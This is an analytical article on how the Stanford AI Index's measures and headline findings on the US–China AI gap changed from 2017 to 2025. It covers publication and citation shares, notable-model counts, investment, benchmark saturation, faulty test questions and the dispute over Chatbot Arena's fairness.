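# How the Stanford AI Index's account of the US–China AI gap changed, 2017–2025

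## What the AI Index is, and how it first compared the two countries by papers and citations

The AI Index is a statistical report on artificial intelligence that a group based at Stanford University has published since 2017, now through the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). No edition is dated 2020, because the third came out in December 2019 and the fourth in March 2021. Journalists and officials often quote the AI Index on how far the United States leads China in AI. Both the reported gap and the way the team measures it have changed a good deal. Up to 2022, the comparison rested largely on research papers and the citations they drew. The 2023 and 2024 editions added counts of important AI models, which put the United States far ahead, and the 2025 edition compared test scores and reported near parity.

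The project grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-running Stanford programme, with some of its start-up money from Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company ByteDance. A steering committee drawn from universities and industry, first chaired by Yoav Shoham of Stanford, directs it. Its purpose, according to Shoham, Perrault and colleagues in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (2018), is to "ground the conversation about AI in data". The team collects some figures itself, for instance by searching legislative records for bills on AI, but it takes many of its country figures from outside partners. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper on the team's instrument for comparing countries, lists LinkedIn as the supplier of hiring data, the analytics firm Quid for private investment, GitHub for software projects and the research group Epoch AI for models. The partner for papers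 was at first the publisher Elsevier, then Elsevier and Microsoft, then a centre at Georgetown University, and these changes matter a great deal to what follows.

The AI Index reports measurements and does not forecast which country will lead. In their introduction to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), co-directors Jack Clark and Raymond Perrault expected AI to keep spreading and investment to keep growing, but they named no winner. The team also did not want to publish a single ranking of countries. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) called such rankings "notoriously tricky" and offered an online tool in which readers choose the settings. The team hoped the tool would dispel the impression that AI is "largely a tussle between the US and China". A "verdict" of the AI Index on the gap can therefore only mean what readers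 learn from its headline findings, the short takeaways and highlights that appear before the charts.

### The 2017 edition

Stanford HAI's first edition, *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), gathered data mainly on the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and venture capital, and on technical performance, such as how well computers understand images. The team called the report US-centric and put China outside its scope, and the report gave no verdict on the gap between the two countries. A year later, Shoham and colleagues attributed the US focus to having few partners abroad.

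The 2017 edition discussed China only in its expert forum, a set of invited comments that the team described as subjective. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture investor and former head of Google in China, wrote there that a US–China duopoly in AI had already arrived. The edition's data did not cover China, so it could not be used to test his claim. Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned in the same forum against measuring only what is easy to measure. The next editions counted published papers, which are among the easiest things to count.

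### Shares of papers and citation impact in 2018 and 2019

For the 2018 edition, Elsevier searched for AI papers in Scopus, its database of nearly 70 million academic documents. It used software to extract about 20,000 terms from AI books, course syllabuses, patents and news articles, and reviewers cut these to 797 keywords. Some terms, such as "neural networks", also appear in biology, so Elsevier trained a classifier on 1,500 hand-picked AI publications to remove false matches. This left about 600,000 papers. Elsevier assigned each author to the country of his or her main organisation. If an author gave only the name of a global company, Elsevier used the country where the company had its headquarters, so someone who wrote just "Google" counted as American even if they worked in an office elsewhere.

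On this count, Europe produced 28% of the AI papers of 2017, China 25% and the United States 17%, so China was already publishing more than the United States in the AI Index's first real comparison. Chinese output had risen 150% in ten years.

It put the United States well ahead on field-weighted citation impact, which compares the citations a region's papers receive with the average for comparable papers. Suppose that AI conference papers from a given year have received an average of ten citations each worldwide. If country A published 100 of them and they received 1,400 citations, its average is 14 and its impact is 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4, or 40% above the world average. If country B published 200 and they received 1,800 citations, its average is nine and its impact is 0.9, even though it has more citations in total than A. Field-weighted citation impact does not depend on how many papers a country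 publishes, whereas a country's share of all citations, which later editions relied on, rises with that number.

Shoham and colleagues reported that US authors were cited 83% more than the global average, and that the citation rate for Chinese authors, also relative to the global average, rose 44% between 2000 and 2016. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a level and the second is growth over time.

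The same edition also compared the two countries' papers at AAAI, a large general AI conference. AAAI accepted 268 papers with US affiliations and 265 with Chinese ones for its February 2018 meeting, so the two countries were about level in accepted papers at this one competitive venue. The acceptance rate was 29% for US papers and 21% for Chinese papers, which implies roughly 920 American submissions and 1,260 Chinese.

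In the 2019 edition, China's share of Scopus papers had reached 28%, up from 10% in 2000, and roughly matched Europe's. Perrault and colleagues put US citation impact at 40% above the world average and about 50% above China's, which implies that China's was around 0.93 times the world average (1.4 divided by 1.5). The US figure had been 83% above average in the 2018 edition, but the definition had changed, so the drop does not mean that American research had collapsed. The 2018 edition compared authors with other authors, while the 2019 edition compared papers with other papers of the same year, subject and type.

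### China passes the United States, on several dates

Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) carried the first headline that gave China a lead in citations. In 2020, Chinese journal papers received 20.7% of the world's AI journal citations and American ones 19.8%, according to Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 225 million publications. Shares of total citations favor countries that publish more, and China published 18.0% of the journal papers that year against 12.3% for the United States. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives about 1.15 for China and 1.61 for the United States. This comparison is rough, since the citations and the papers may not match exactly, but it suggests that the typical American journal paper still drew some 40% more citations than the typical Chinese one, consistent with the older finding of a US lead per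 paper.

At conferences, where much of the leading work in AI first appears, the American lead was far larger, with 40.1% of citations in 2020 against China's 11.8%. The team noted that the database's conference records for 2020 were incomplete. One of the edition's nine top takeaways was that the United States had had significantly more AI conference papers than China throughout the decade, but the chapter showed China overtaking the United States in conference papers in 2019. In the chapter's highlights, the claim is more carefully limited to *cited* conference papers.

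The editions also give more than one date for when China overtook the United States in number of papers. Perrault and colleagues dated it to 2006, while the 2021 edition puts China ahead briefly in 2004 and again from 2017. The 2006 date is based on journal and conference papers in Scopus, and the 2004 and 2017 dates on journal papers alone in Microsoft Academic Graph. Microsoft's database is larger, but Scopus, which covers mostly peer-reviewed work, includes some publications that Microsoft's lacks. The Scopus data also changed between editions, because Elsevier supplied an entirely new set of publications for the 2021 edition after changing how it indexed them.

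From the 2022 edition on, the Index's data no longer show when China passed the United States in journal papers. The team switched to data from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which merges several collections, including Microsoft's and the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database. The CSET series begins in 2010, and China leads in journal papers in every year of it. China's share of journal papers was 18.0% for 2020 in the 2021 edition and 31.0% for 2021 in the 2022 edition. No country's research grows that much in a year, so most of the jump must come from the change of source. All the databases indicate that China passed the United States in volume at some point and stayed ahead, but the year is too uncertain to quote without naming the database and the type of paper.

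### How a "dominant" citation lead became an eroding one

According to the highlights of the 2022 edition, China published 63.2% more journal, conference and preprint papers than the United States in 2021, while the United States held a "dominant lead" in citations of conference papers and preprints. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) reported that the United States was still ahead on those citations, "but those leads are slowly eroding".

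Because full publication records arrive late, the team ended the 2023 edition's series at 2021, the same final year as in the previous edition. The lead on these charts shrank because the measurement changed, as the two editions' different figures for 2021 show, and not because of anything that happened in 2022.

| Share of world total, 2021 | 2022 edition: US | 2022 edition: China | 2023 edition: US | 2023 edition: China |
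|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal papers | 13.7% | 31.0% | 10.0% | 39.8% |
| Journal citations | 17.5% | 27.8% | 15.1% | 29.1% |
| Conference papers | 16.9% | 27.6% | 17.2% | 26.2% |
| Conference citations | 29.5% | 15.3% | 23.9% | 22.0% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the American lead in conference citations for 2021 shrank from 14 percentage points to under two. CSET announced one change in its method. It had included only English-language papers for the 2022 edition, and for 2023 it added Chinese-language papers, which it found by Chinese keywords. The count of AI publications for 2021 rose from about 334,000 to almost 500,000. The change easily explains the jump in China's share of journal papers. It explains the shift in conference citations less clearly, since the shares of conference papers hardly moved. The extra Chinese-language papers may have added citations of their own,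 or more citations of recent Chinese work may have reached the databases in the year between editions. How much each contributed is unclear.

The word "eroding" still had some support. In the 2023 edition's series, which uses one method from 2010 on, the gap in conference citations narrows over time. The direction is probably right, but anyone who read the change of wording between the two editions as a year of Chinese progress was misled. The totals changed again in Stanford HAI's *2024 AI Index Report* (2024). After CSET changed its methods and sources again, the report put the world's AI publications for 2022 at about 240,000, half the previous edition's figure for 2021.

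The 2022 and 2023 editions also highlighted papers that American and Chinese researchers wrote together. These papers complicate the idea of a race, since neither country can claim them as its own. Stanford HAI first counted 9,660 of them for 2021, five times as many as in 2010 and more than any other two countries shared. The 2023 edition revised the count to about 10,500, a fourfold rise since 2010, but reported growth of only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest since 2010. The next pair in that edition, Britain and China, shared about 4,100. CSET counted each paper once for each pair of countries among its authors, regardless of the number of authors.

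### Papers and the ability to build leading systems

All these figures measure research output, which is not enough to show which country can build the best AI systems. By 2022 companies were building most of those systems. The 2023 edition counted 32 significant machine learning systems from industry that year and three from academia. Papers come mostly from universities, even more so in China than in the United States. In the 2018 edition, about 92% of Chinese AI papers and 81% of American ones had at least one academic author, and the corporate share of US papers was 6.6 times the Chinese share. In the 2021 edition, the largest contributors to peer-reviewed papers after academia were companies in the United States (19.2%) and government institutions in China (15.6%).

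The 2018 and 2022 editions both counted more AI papers from China than from the United States, but their figures suggest that the United States led in papers from companies, which were building the AI systems. According to the 2022 edition, companies accounted for 9.8% of American AI publications and 3.9% of Chinese ones. If China published 63% more papers overall, American companies still published about one and a half times as many as Chinese companies did. The same calculation with the 2018 edition's figures gives about four and a half times as many. Both results are rough, and the 2022 figure leaves out papers whose authors' sector CSET could not identify (18% of the American total and 24% of the Chinese). The two results come from different databases, so they do not show a trend.

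Nine of the ten institutions with the most AI publications in 2021 were Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 5,099. Stanford HAI cautioned that many Chinese research bodies are large, centralised organisations with thousands of researchers. Corporate papers are also only a partial guide to companies' AI work. In natural language processing, the field closest to today's chatbots, the top ten included Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Alibaba, but not OpenAI, which had released GPT-2 in 2019. Many consider GPT-2 the first large language model.

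A strong publication record shows that a country has many trained researchers, and the AAAI acceptances suggest that a good number of China's were competitive by 2018. But a country can publish many papers without having the computing power and money that a leading system requires, and its rivals can read those papers too. Michael Sellitto, a member of the AI Index steering committee, told the trade publication Tech Monitor that most academic AI research is meant for open publication, so Chinese researchers could read the results of American projects even if the two countries stopped working together.

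## Counting important models: the US lead in the 2023 and 2024 editions

In the 2023 edition, the AI Index team added a second measure alongside its paper statistics, the number of important AI models each country had produced. The team took the list of models from Epoch AI's database, which goes back to the 1950s, and determined each model's country itself. Epoch AI had built the database for a study of how much computing power AI systems use. Stanford HAI first called the entries "significant machine learning systems" and later "notable models".

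### How a model enters the list and a country's total

Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand. Under the rules in the *Epoch Database Guide*, which date from about the time of the 2024 edition, a model was notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks for scoring models), had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, or had many users.

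The rules have since changed. As of June 2026, Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets the citation threshold at 5,000 and defines significant use as more than a million monthly users. A model can also qualify on training cost alone, if that cost exceeds $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If the most expensive model were Google's Gemini Ultra, at Stanford HAI's estimate of $191 million, the threshold would be about $1.9 million. Staff can also add a model at their discretion.

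A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works for an institution based there. A model with nine authors at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution therefore adds one to each country's total. The appendix to the 2023 edition describes a finer method, which would give the United States 0.9 of that model and China 0.1, but the team counted whole models in its country totals.

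Joint work inflated the 2023 country totals in particular. The 2024 edition's sector chart adds up to 89 models for 2023, while the ten countries on its country chart add up to 109, so at least 20 of the country credits are repeats. The charts do not show how many of the repeats were American-Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Records* describes a different rule for the group's own database, which classifies models by the country of the developing organisation and has a "Multinational" label for organisations with ties to several countries.

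### The series and its revisions

The table gives each year's count as the team first published it. The last column gives the same year's total from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Year of models | Edition | US | China | Europe | All models, first count | All models, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2023 | 16 | 3 | 12 (UK 8) | 38 | 91 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 61 | 15 | 25 (EU 21, UK 4) | 89 | 119 |
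| 2024 | 2025 | 40 | 15 | 3 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 95 | 95 |

Later editions raised the counts for every earlier year because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its data. The AI Index mentions this in footnotes, but the headline figures people quote are the first counts.

Most of the apparent American surge from 16 models to 61 comes from these additions. The team took its data for the 2023 edition on November 14, 2022, before the year ended. In October 2023 Epoch AI checked its database for missing notable systems, and that autumn it was planning to add 1,000 more systems. By the 2025 edition, the total for 2022 had grown from 38 to 86. That edition's data show a 22% increase in notable models from 2022 to 2023, while the first counts imply 134%.

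China's figure of three for 2022 was also much too low. The 2024 edition reported that the European Union and Britain together had passed China for the first time since 2019, but the 2023 edition had already put them ahead by 12 to three in 2022. The later data must therefore have shown China at least level with them that year.

The fall in the American count from 61 to 40 also needs to be read with care. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) suggested that larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might explain why every major region had fewer models. But slow data entry explains a good part of the decline. The snapshot of March 17, 2025 contained 61 models worldwide for 2024, and the one taken eleven months later contained 98. Between the two snapshots, the worldwide drop from 2023 to 2024 shrank from 42% to 18%.

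The sector figures also suggest that late entries were the cause. In the first counts, models from companies alone rose from 51 in 2023 to 55 in 2024, while models from universities, alone or with companies, fell from 36 to five. University models often qualify through citations, which take years to accumulate. Stanford HAI cautioned that its count of zero purely academic models for 2024 meant only that Epoch AI had not yet identified any.

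The change in criteria is a weaker explanation. Epoch AI's *Changelog* gives no date for the higher citation threshold, but very few models have even 1,000 citations within a year of release, so raising it would mostly remove older models. Allowing models to qualify by training cost would tend to add recent ones. There was probably some real decline, but it was smaller than the drop from 61 to 40.

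The 2026 edition also implies that the much-quoted 2024 count of 40 American models to 15 Chinese was too low for both countries. Stanford HAI reported in that edition that releases fell in all major regions in 2025, when the United States had 50 models and China 30. The revised 2024 counts must therefore be above 50 and above 30, so China's count for that year at least doubled between the 2025 and 2026 editions. If few of the 98 models were joint work, the United States had at most about 67 of them, and its lead was close to two to one, compared with 2.7 to one in the original counts. Chinese models seem to have been added to the database later than American ones.

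### The 2024 edition's wording

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* called the United States "the leading source of top AI models" in its chapter highlights, with 61 notable models "far outpacing" the European Union's 21 and China's 15. "Top" did not necessarily mean best-performing, because a model could qualify by being widly cited or historically important. The chapter compares countries by number of models, not test scores, so it does not show how far China's best model was behind America's. The United States did lead on quality at that time, since Stanford HAI later put the 2023 gap in double digits on major benchmarks.

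The same chapter also includes a count of foundation models, which are very large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The United States had 109 of these in 2023 and China had 20. The data came from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford project, and the team noted that it might underreport models from China and South Korea.

The 2023 edition had a similar wording problem. According to its highlights, American institutions produced 54% of the world's large language and multimodal models in 2022. The chart behind the claim shows the share of authors, not of models, and covers only models that the AI Index steering committee selected by hand. Chinese institutions had 8% of the authors, and the only Chinese model on the list for 2022 was GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University.

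### Private investment and the country ranking

The United States had an even larger lead in private AI investment. The 2023 edition put investment in 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China, a ratio of 3.5 to one. *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing by the American policy group SCSP, cites the 2024 edition as showing that US investment in 2023 was almost nine times China's. The next two editions reported $109.1 billion against $9.3 billion for 2024, about 12 to one, and $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion for 2025, about 23 to one.

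These figures cover only private investment. Chinese state-backed funds also finance AI companies, so the figures understate what China spends, and the full gap is probably narrower than 23 to one.

Between the 2023 and 2026 editions, the American lead in first counts of notable models shrank from 5.3:1 to 1.7:1, while the lead in private investment grew more than sixfold. Improving coverage of China may explain some of the narrowing in model counts, but there is little reason in these figures to treat investment as a proxy for the number of models a country produces.

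In 2019 the AI Index team avoided producing a single ranking of countries, but Stanford HAI announced one in November 2024. *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) used the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which combines 42 indicators into one score, and placed the United States first among 36 countries, China second and Britain third. According to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*, a year later the United States scored 78.6, China scored 36.95 and India took third place.

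The ranking adds little independent evidence because it partly repeats the figures above: its indicators include notable models and private investment. It also depends on how the indicators are combined. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, small countries such as Singapore move to the front once the indicators are adjusted for population. The tool also scores areas such as education, diversity and policy, so a US score twice as high as China's does not mean that American AI is twice as good.

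### What a count of models can show

A count adds as much to a country's total for a system that draws or plays games as for the most capable chatbot of the year. Of the 37 systems from 2022 that Epoch AI had sorted by field, 23 worked with language, and the rest included systems for drawing, speech and games. A count also favors companies that release many models. OpenAI alone had 19 of the notable models of 2025, although Epoch AI tries to list only the largest version when a company releases several related models.

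The count is also unstable because the numbers are small and the coverage changes. In 2023 the European Union had 21 models to China's 15, and a year later Europe as a whole had three to China's 15. European AI did not collapse in that time, so changes in China's count also deserve caution.

The list may also miss Chinese work that draws little attention in English. Epoch AI acknowledged this in an analysis of the computing power behind Chinese models. Its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents, and Chinese models had historically been less likely to qualify as notable, so the group dropped the notability requirement for that analysis. It believed it missed few frontier models. If so, the missing models are mostly behind the frontier, and leaving them out lowers China's total but has little effect on a comparison of the best systems.

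Even a perfect count of important models would not show how far apart the two countries' best models are. The US could lead 61 to 15 whether the best Chinese model was one month or three years behind the best American one. Epoch AI estimated the gap by measuring the models' abilities and found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023.

A country with many developers can try more approaches at once, trains more engineers who know how to build large models, and depends less on one company. Comparing only countries' best models would miss these strengths. That is a fair reason to count, but it supports counting developers rather than models, and the American lead in developers is much less clear. The AI Index's charts of leading organisations show nine American and five Chinese organisations with at least two notable models each for 2024, and seven of each for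 2025. OpenAI and Google together had 31 notable models in 2025, against a US total of 50, so much of the American lead came from two companies. SCSP, writing after the 2024 edition, had already credited China with the most developers of large language models in the world.

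## The 2025 edition's finding of near parity on tests

In the 2025 edition, published that April, the AI Index team compared how well the two countries' best models scored on the same tests. It still counted notable models, 40 American and 15 Chinese, but the test scores were much closer. Stanford HAI headed the finding "The gap between Chinese and US models closes". Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025) reported that Chinese models had reached near parity on two key benchmarks, a year after trailing by double digits. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), written for policymakers, was more cautious, stating that the gap had narrowed to less than 10 percentage points on every benchmark in the comparison.

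### The tests and the reported gaps

The comparison used four benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, and graders run the model's code to see whether it works. MATH has 12,500 competition-level math problems. MMMU has expert-level questions from many disciplines that require a model to understand images as well as text.

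| Benchmark | US lead, end of 2023 (points) | US lead, end of 2024 (points) | Best score in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.5 | 0.3 | 92.3% (OpenAI's o1-preview) |
| HumanEval | 31.6 | 3.7 | 100% (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a special prompting method) |
| MATH | 24.3 | 1.6 | 97.9% (OpenAI's o3-mini) |
| MMMU | 13.5 | 8.1 | 78.2% (OpenAI's o1) |

The 2025 AI Index also cites results from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The best American model scored 9.26% higher than the best Chinese model in January 2024 and 1.70% higher in February 2025.

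### How the team calculated the gaps

Each benchmark gap is the best American score minus the best Chinese score on that test, so different gaps may involve different pairs of models. The team took scores from leaderboards, from public repositories such as Papers With Code, and from companies' papers, blog posts and product announcements, rather than running the tests itself. It assumed that the companies' figures were accurate. The collection date is unclear because a footnote gives early January 2025 for the chapter's benchmark data, while the description of the method gives mid-February.

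In the same chapter, Stanford HAI gave reasons to doubt the scores that companies report. Developers sometimes use unusual prompting techniques that raise their scores, as Google did when it reported Gemini Ultra's MMLU result. Published MMLU scores can also differ from what academic researchers later measure by as much as five points, far more than the reported American lead of 0.3 points.

The charts comparing the two countries on the four benchmarks do not name any models, but other parts of the chapter give MMMU scores for Google's Gemini (59.4% at the end of 2023) and o1 (78.2% a year later). If these were the American scores, the best Chinese models scored 45.9% and 70.1%.

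The MMLU figures are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before answering, had scored 92.3% by September 2024. A gap of 0.3 points would mean that a Chinese model scored 92.0%, but the chapter mentions no such model. The team probably left out o1-preview and compared more conventional models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 88.0%. If so, the American lead on MMLU at the end of 2024 was closer to four points.

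### Why gaps shrink when scores approach 100%

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) cites a more formal definition, in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores have reached a practical ceiling. By early 2025, MMLU, HumanEval and MATH were saturated or nearly so. Stanford HAI listed MMLU and HumanEval as saturated in the same highlights that used them to report the closing of the gap. The American lead was largest on MMMU, the only one of the four benchmarks where the best score was still well short of 90%.

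As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this S-shaped path with a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steep the curve is. The formula simplifies ability to a single number. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a curve of this kind also holds for single questions if a model's total score contains all the information the test gives about its ability.

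Suppose that a is 1 and that the best Chinese model is always exactly one unit of ability behind the best American one.

| US ability minus difficulty | US score | Chinese score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 15 |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 3 |

The gap in scores can shrink while the lag, the time one country takes to reach the other's level, stays the same. If both countries' models gain one unit of ability a year, China is one year behind in every row, but someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that it had almost caught up.

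The same formula converts the MMMU scores back into ability. With the scores calculated above and *a* = 1, the American lead in ability fell from 0.54 units to 0.43, or by about a fifth. The lead in percentage points fell by two fifths, so about half of the apparent narrowing on MMMU came from the shape of the curve.

Saturation explains much less of the change on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. If that was the best American score that year, the best Chinese score was 68.9%. If China had stayed equally far behind in ability while the American score rose to 92.3%, the gap at the end of 2024 would have been about 12 points. Even the corrected gap was only around four points, so Chinese models probably did catch up a good deal on the knowledge that MMLU tests.

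Two harder tests in the chapter support this. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, o1 led with 35.5%. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late December 2024, scored 33.8%. Both scores were too far below 100% for saturation to have hidden a large gap. On MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU with more answer choices, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had the highest score on the chart, 84.0%, but the chart did not include o1 or o1-preview.

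### Faulty questions and small differences

Mistakes in the tests can also distort small gaps between high scores. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, for unclear wording, wrong answer keys, and missing or multiple correct answers. The team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology sample.

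On a test of 14,000 questions, 6.49% is about 900, while a lead of 0.3 points is about 42. In some subjects, such as professional law, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues took this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the published answers during training.

Correcting the errors can move a Chinese model up or down the rankings. Alibaba's Qwen2 came first on the college chemistry questions as published, but eighth out of ten leading models when Gema and colleagues counted only the sound questions. About 5% of the grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark are also invalid. According to Truong and colleagues, revising the questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from the third-lowest score in their comparison to the second-highest. Faulty questions therefore make the American lead uncertain, but they do not clearly overstate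 or understate it.

Another weakness of HumanEval is that it has only 164 problems. Each is worth 0.6 points, so the American lead of 3.7 points at the end of 2024 was about six problems. A model that solves 95% of such problems on average would typically score almost two points above or below 95% on a new set of the same length. The AI Index team gave no margins of error for its gaps, and many benchmark developers give none either. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most did not report whether differences in results were statistically significant.

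### What the Arena percentages mean

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, so faulty questions are not a problem there. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the visitor can then vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both, and learns the models' names only after voting.

The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in games and sports. It takes the strength of each opponent into account, so a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. The difference in score between two models, d, gives the probability that voters prefer the higher-scoring one, leaving ties aside:

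probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In February 2025 the best American model had 1,385 points and the best Chinese model 1,362. With d = 23, the formula implies that voters would have preferred the American model about 53% of the time, which is close to an even split.

The figure of 1.70% is much harder to interpret. It is the gap in points divided by a score, since 23 ÷ 1,362 is about 1.7%. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and only differences between scores affect the predicted votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the predictions would stay the same but the American lead would fall to 1.0%, while subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 6.4%. The percentage is therefore not comparable with the percentage-point gaps on MMLU or MATH.

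Voters' preference for the American model did weaken. The chart's scale runs from 1,100 to 1,400, so the 9.26% lead in January 2024 must have been roughly 100 to 120 points. At that lead, voters would have preferred the American model about 65% of the time, compared with 53% thirteen months later.

The shrinking US lead on Arena is the best evidence in the 2025 edition that Chinese models were catching up. Arena scores have no maximum, so the narrowing cannot be explained by both countries' models approaching a perfect score. Voters can still find it hard to tell two strong models apart, particularly on easy prompts, where both answers may be good and style may decide the vote. Style affected the ranking on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated benchmark built from Arena prompts. OpenAI's o1-mini came first in the ordinary ranking, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first once the scores were adjusted for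 style.

Arena's ranking also differs from the results of some practical tests. In February 2025 Anthropic's best model had 1,284 points, 78 fewer than DeepSeek's. Yet systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet held several top places on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software.

Arena publishes scores only for publicly available models. OpenAI had announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, but at the time only selected researchers and developers could use it. The 23-point gap therefore compares released models and does not show how far ahead American companies were in their own laboratories.

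### One Chinese model behind two findings

The Arena chart comparing the two countries also omits the models' names, but another chart in the chapter gives the best score for each of several companies. In that chart, 1,385 is the score of a Google model and 1,362 that of a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model was almost certainly R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek-V3 was only seventh in an Arena ranking from that month that does not include R1.

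A third chart compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed-weight ones. It ends on the same two scores, 1,362 for the best open model and 1,385 for the best closed one. DeepSeek's model was both Chinese and open-weight, so the same pair of models accounts for both the 1.70% gap between open and closed models in the highlight "Open-weight models catch up" and the 1.70% gap between the two countries in the body of the chapter. Readers could easily mistake these for two separate pieces of evidence.

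At the start of 2024, the best closed model led the best open one by 8.04%, and the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.26%, so the best open model was not Chinese.

The timing also matters because the result relies on R1. In a ranking of Arena votes on coding prompts that includes V3 but not R1, DeepSeek-V3 was the best Chinese model with 1,317 points, 52 behind Google's leading model. With that gap, voters would be expected to prefer the American model 57% of the time. The coding and overall rankings are not directly comparable, but the overall gap would probably have been wider than 23 points if the team had taken its Arena data a month earlier.

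### The dispute over Arena's fairness

Three weeks after the 2025 edition appeared, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized Arena. Using data on two million Arena comparisons and 243 models, it found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025.

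Choosing the best of several results raises a score even if the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, which they put at around 100 points for ten versions in one passage of their paper and around 50 points for 20 versions in another.

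"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, argued that large American companies received more data from the site. Google and OpenAI each had about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. Companies can use such data to train models that appeal to Arena's voters. In one experiment, a model trained on a mixture containing 70% Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 23.5% for a version trained without any.

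Arena, which operates the site, rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said that the two identical copies' scores did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. It also noted that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

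The two sides disagree less about open models than the exchange suggests. Arena put their share at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of reporting only 8.8%. But the paper reported 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%.

The size of the private-testing effect matters most for comparing the two countries, because the American lead was only 23 points and Google, which held the top score, was one of the heaviest users of private tests. By Arena's estimate, 50 tests could account for at most about half of that lead, and Google's ten for less. If the gains were as large as in the researchers' simulation, private testing could account for the whole lead, and voters may have liked DeepSeek's model as much as Google's.

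## How the claims held up against DeepSeek, Qwen and later models

Each of the AI Index's claims can be judged by whether it was accurate for its date, whether it still held a year later, and whether its measure tracked what readers took it to mean. A claim can meet the first two criteria but not the third. For instance, the United States had more notable models than China in 2023 and 2024, but many readers took the count as a ranking of quality.

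DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, between the 2024 and 2025 editions, so both models are a fair test of the 2024 edition's claims. The 2025 edition used R1 as evidence, and only models released after February 2025 are a fair test of its claims.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1 against the American models of their time

DeepSeek compared V3 with two American models that, like V3, are not reasoning models. These are some of the scores, in percent, from its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

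| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 65.0 | 49.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 50.8 | 38.8 |
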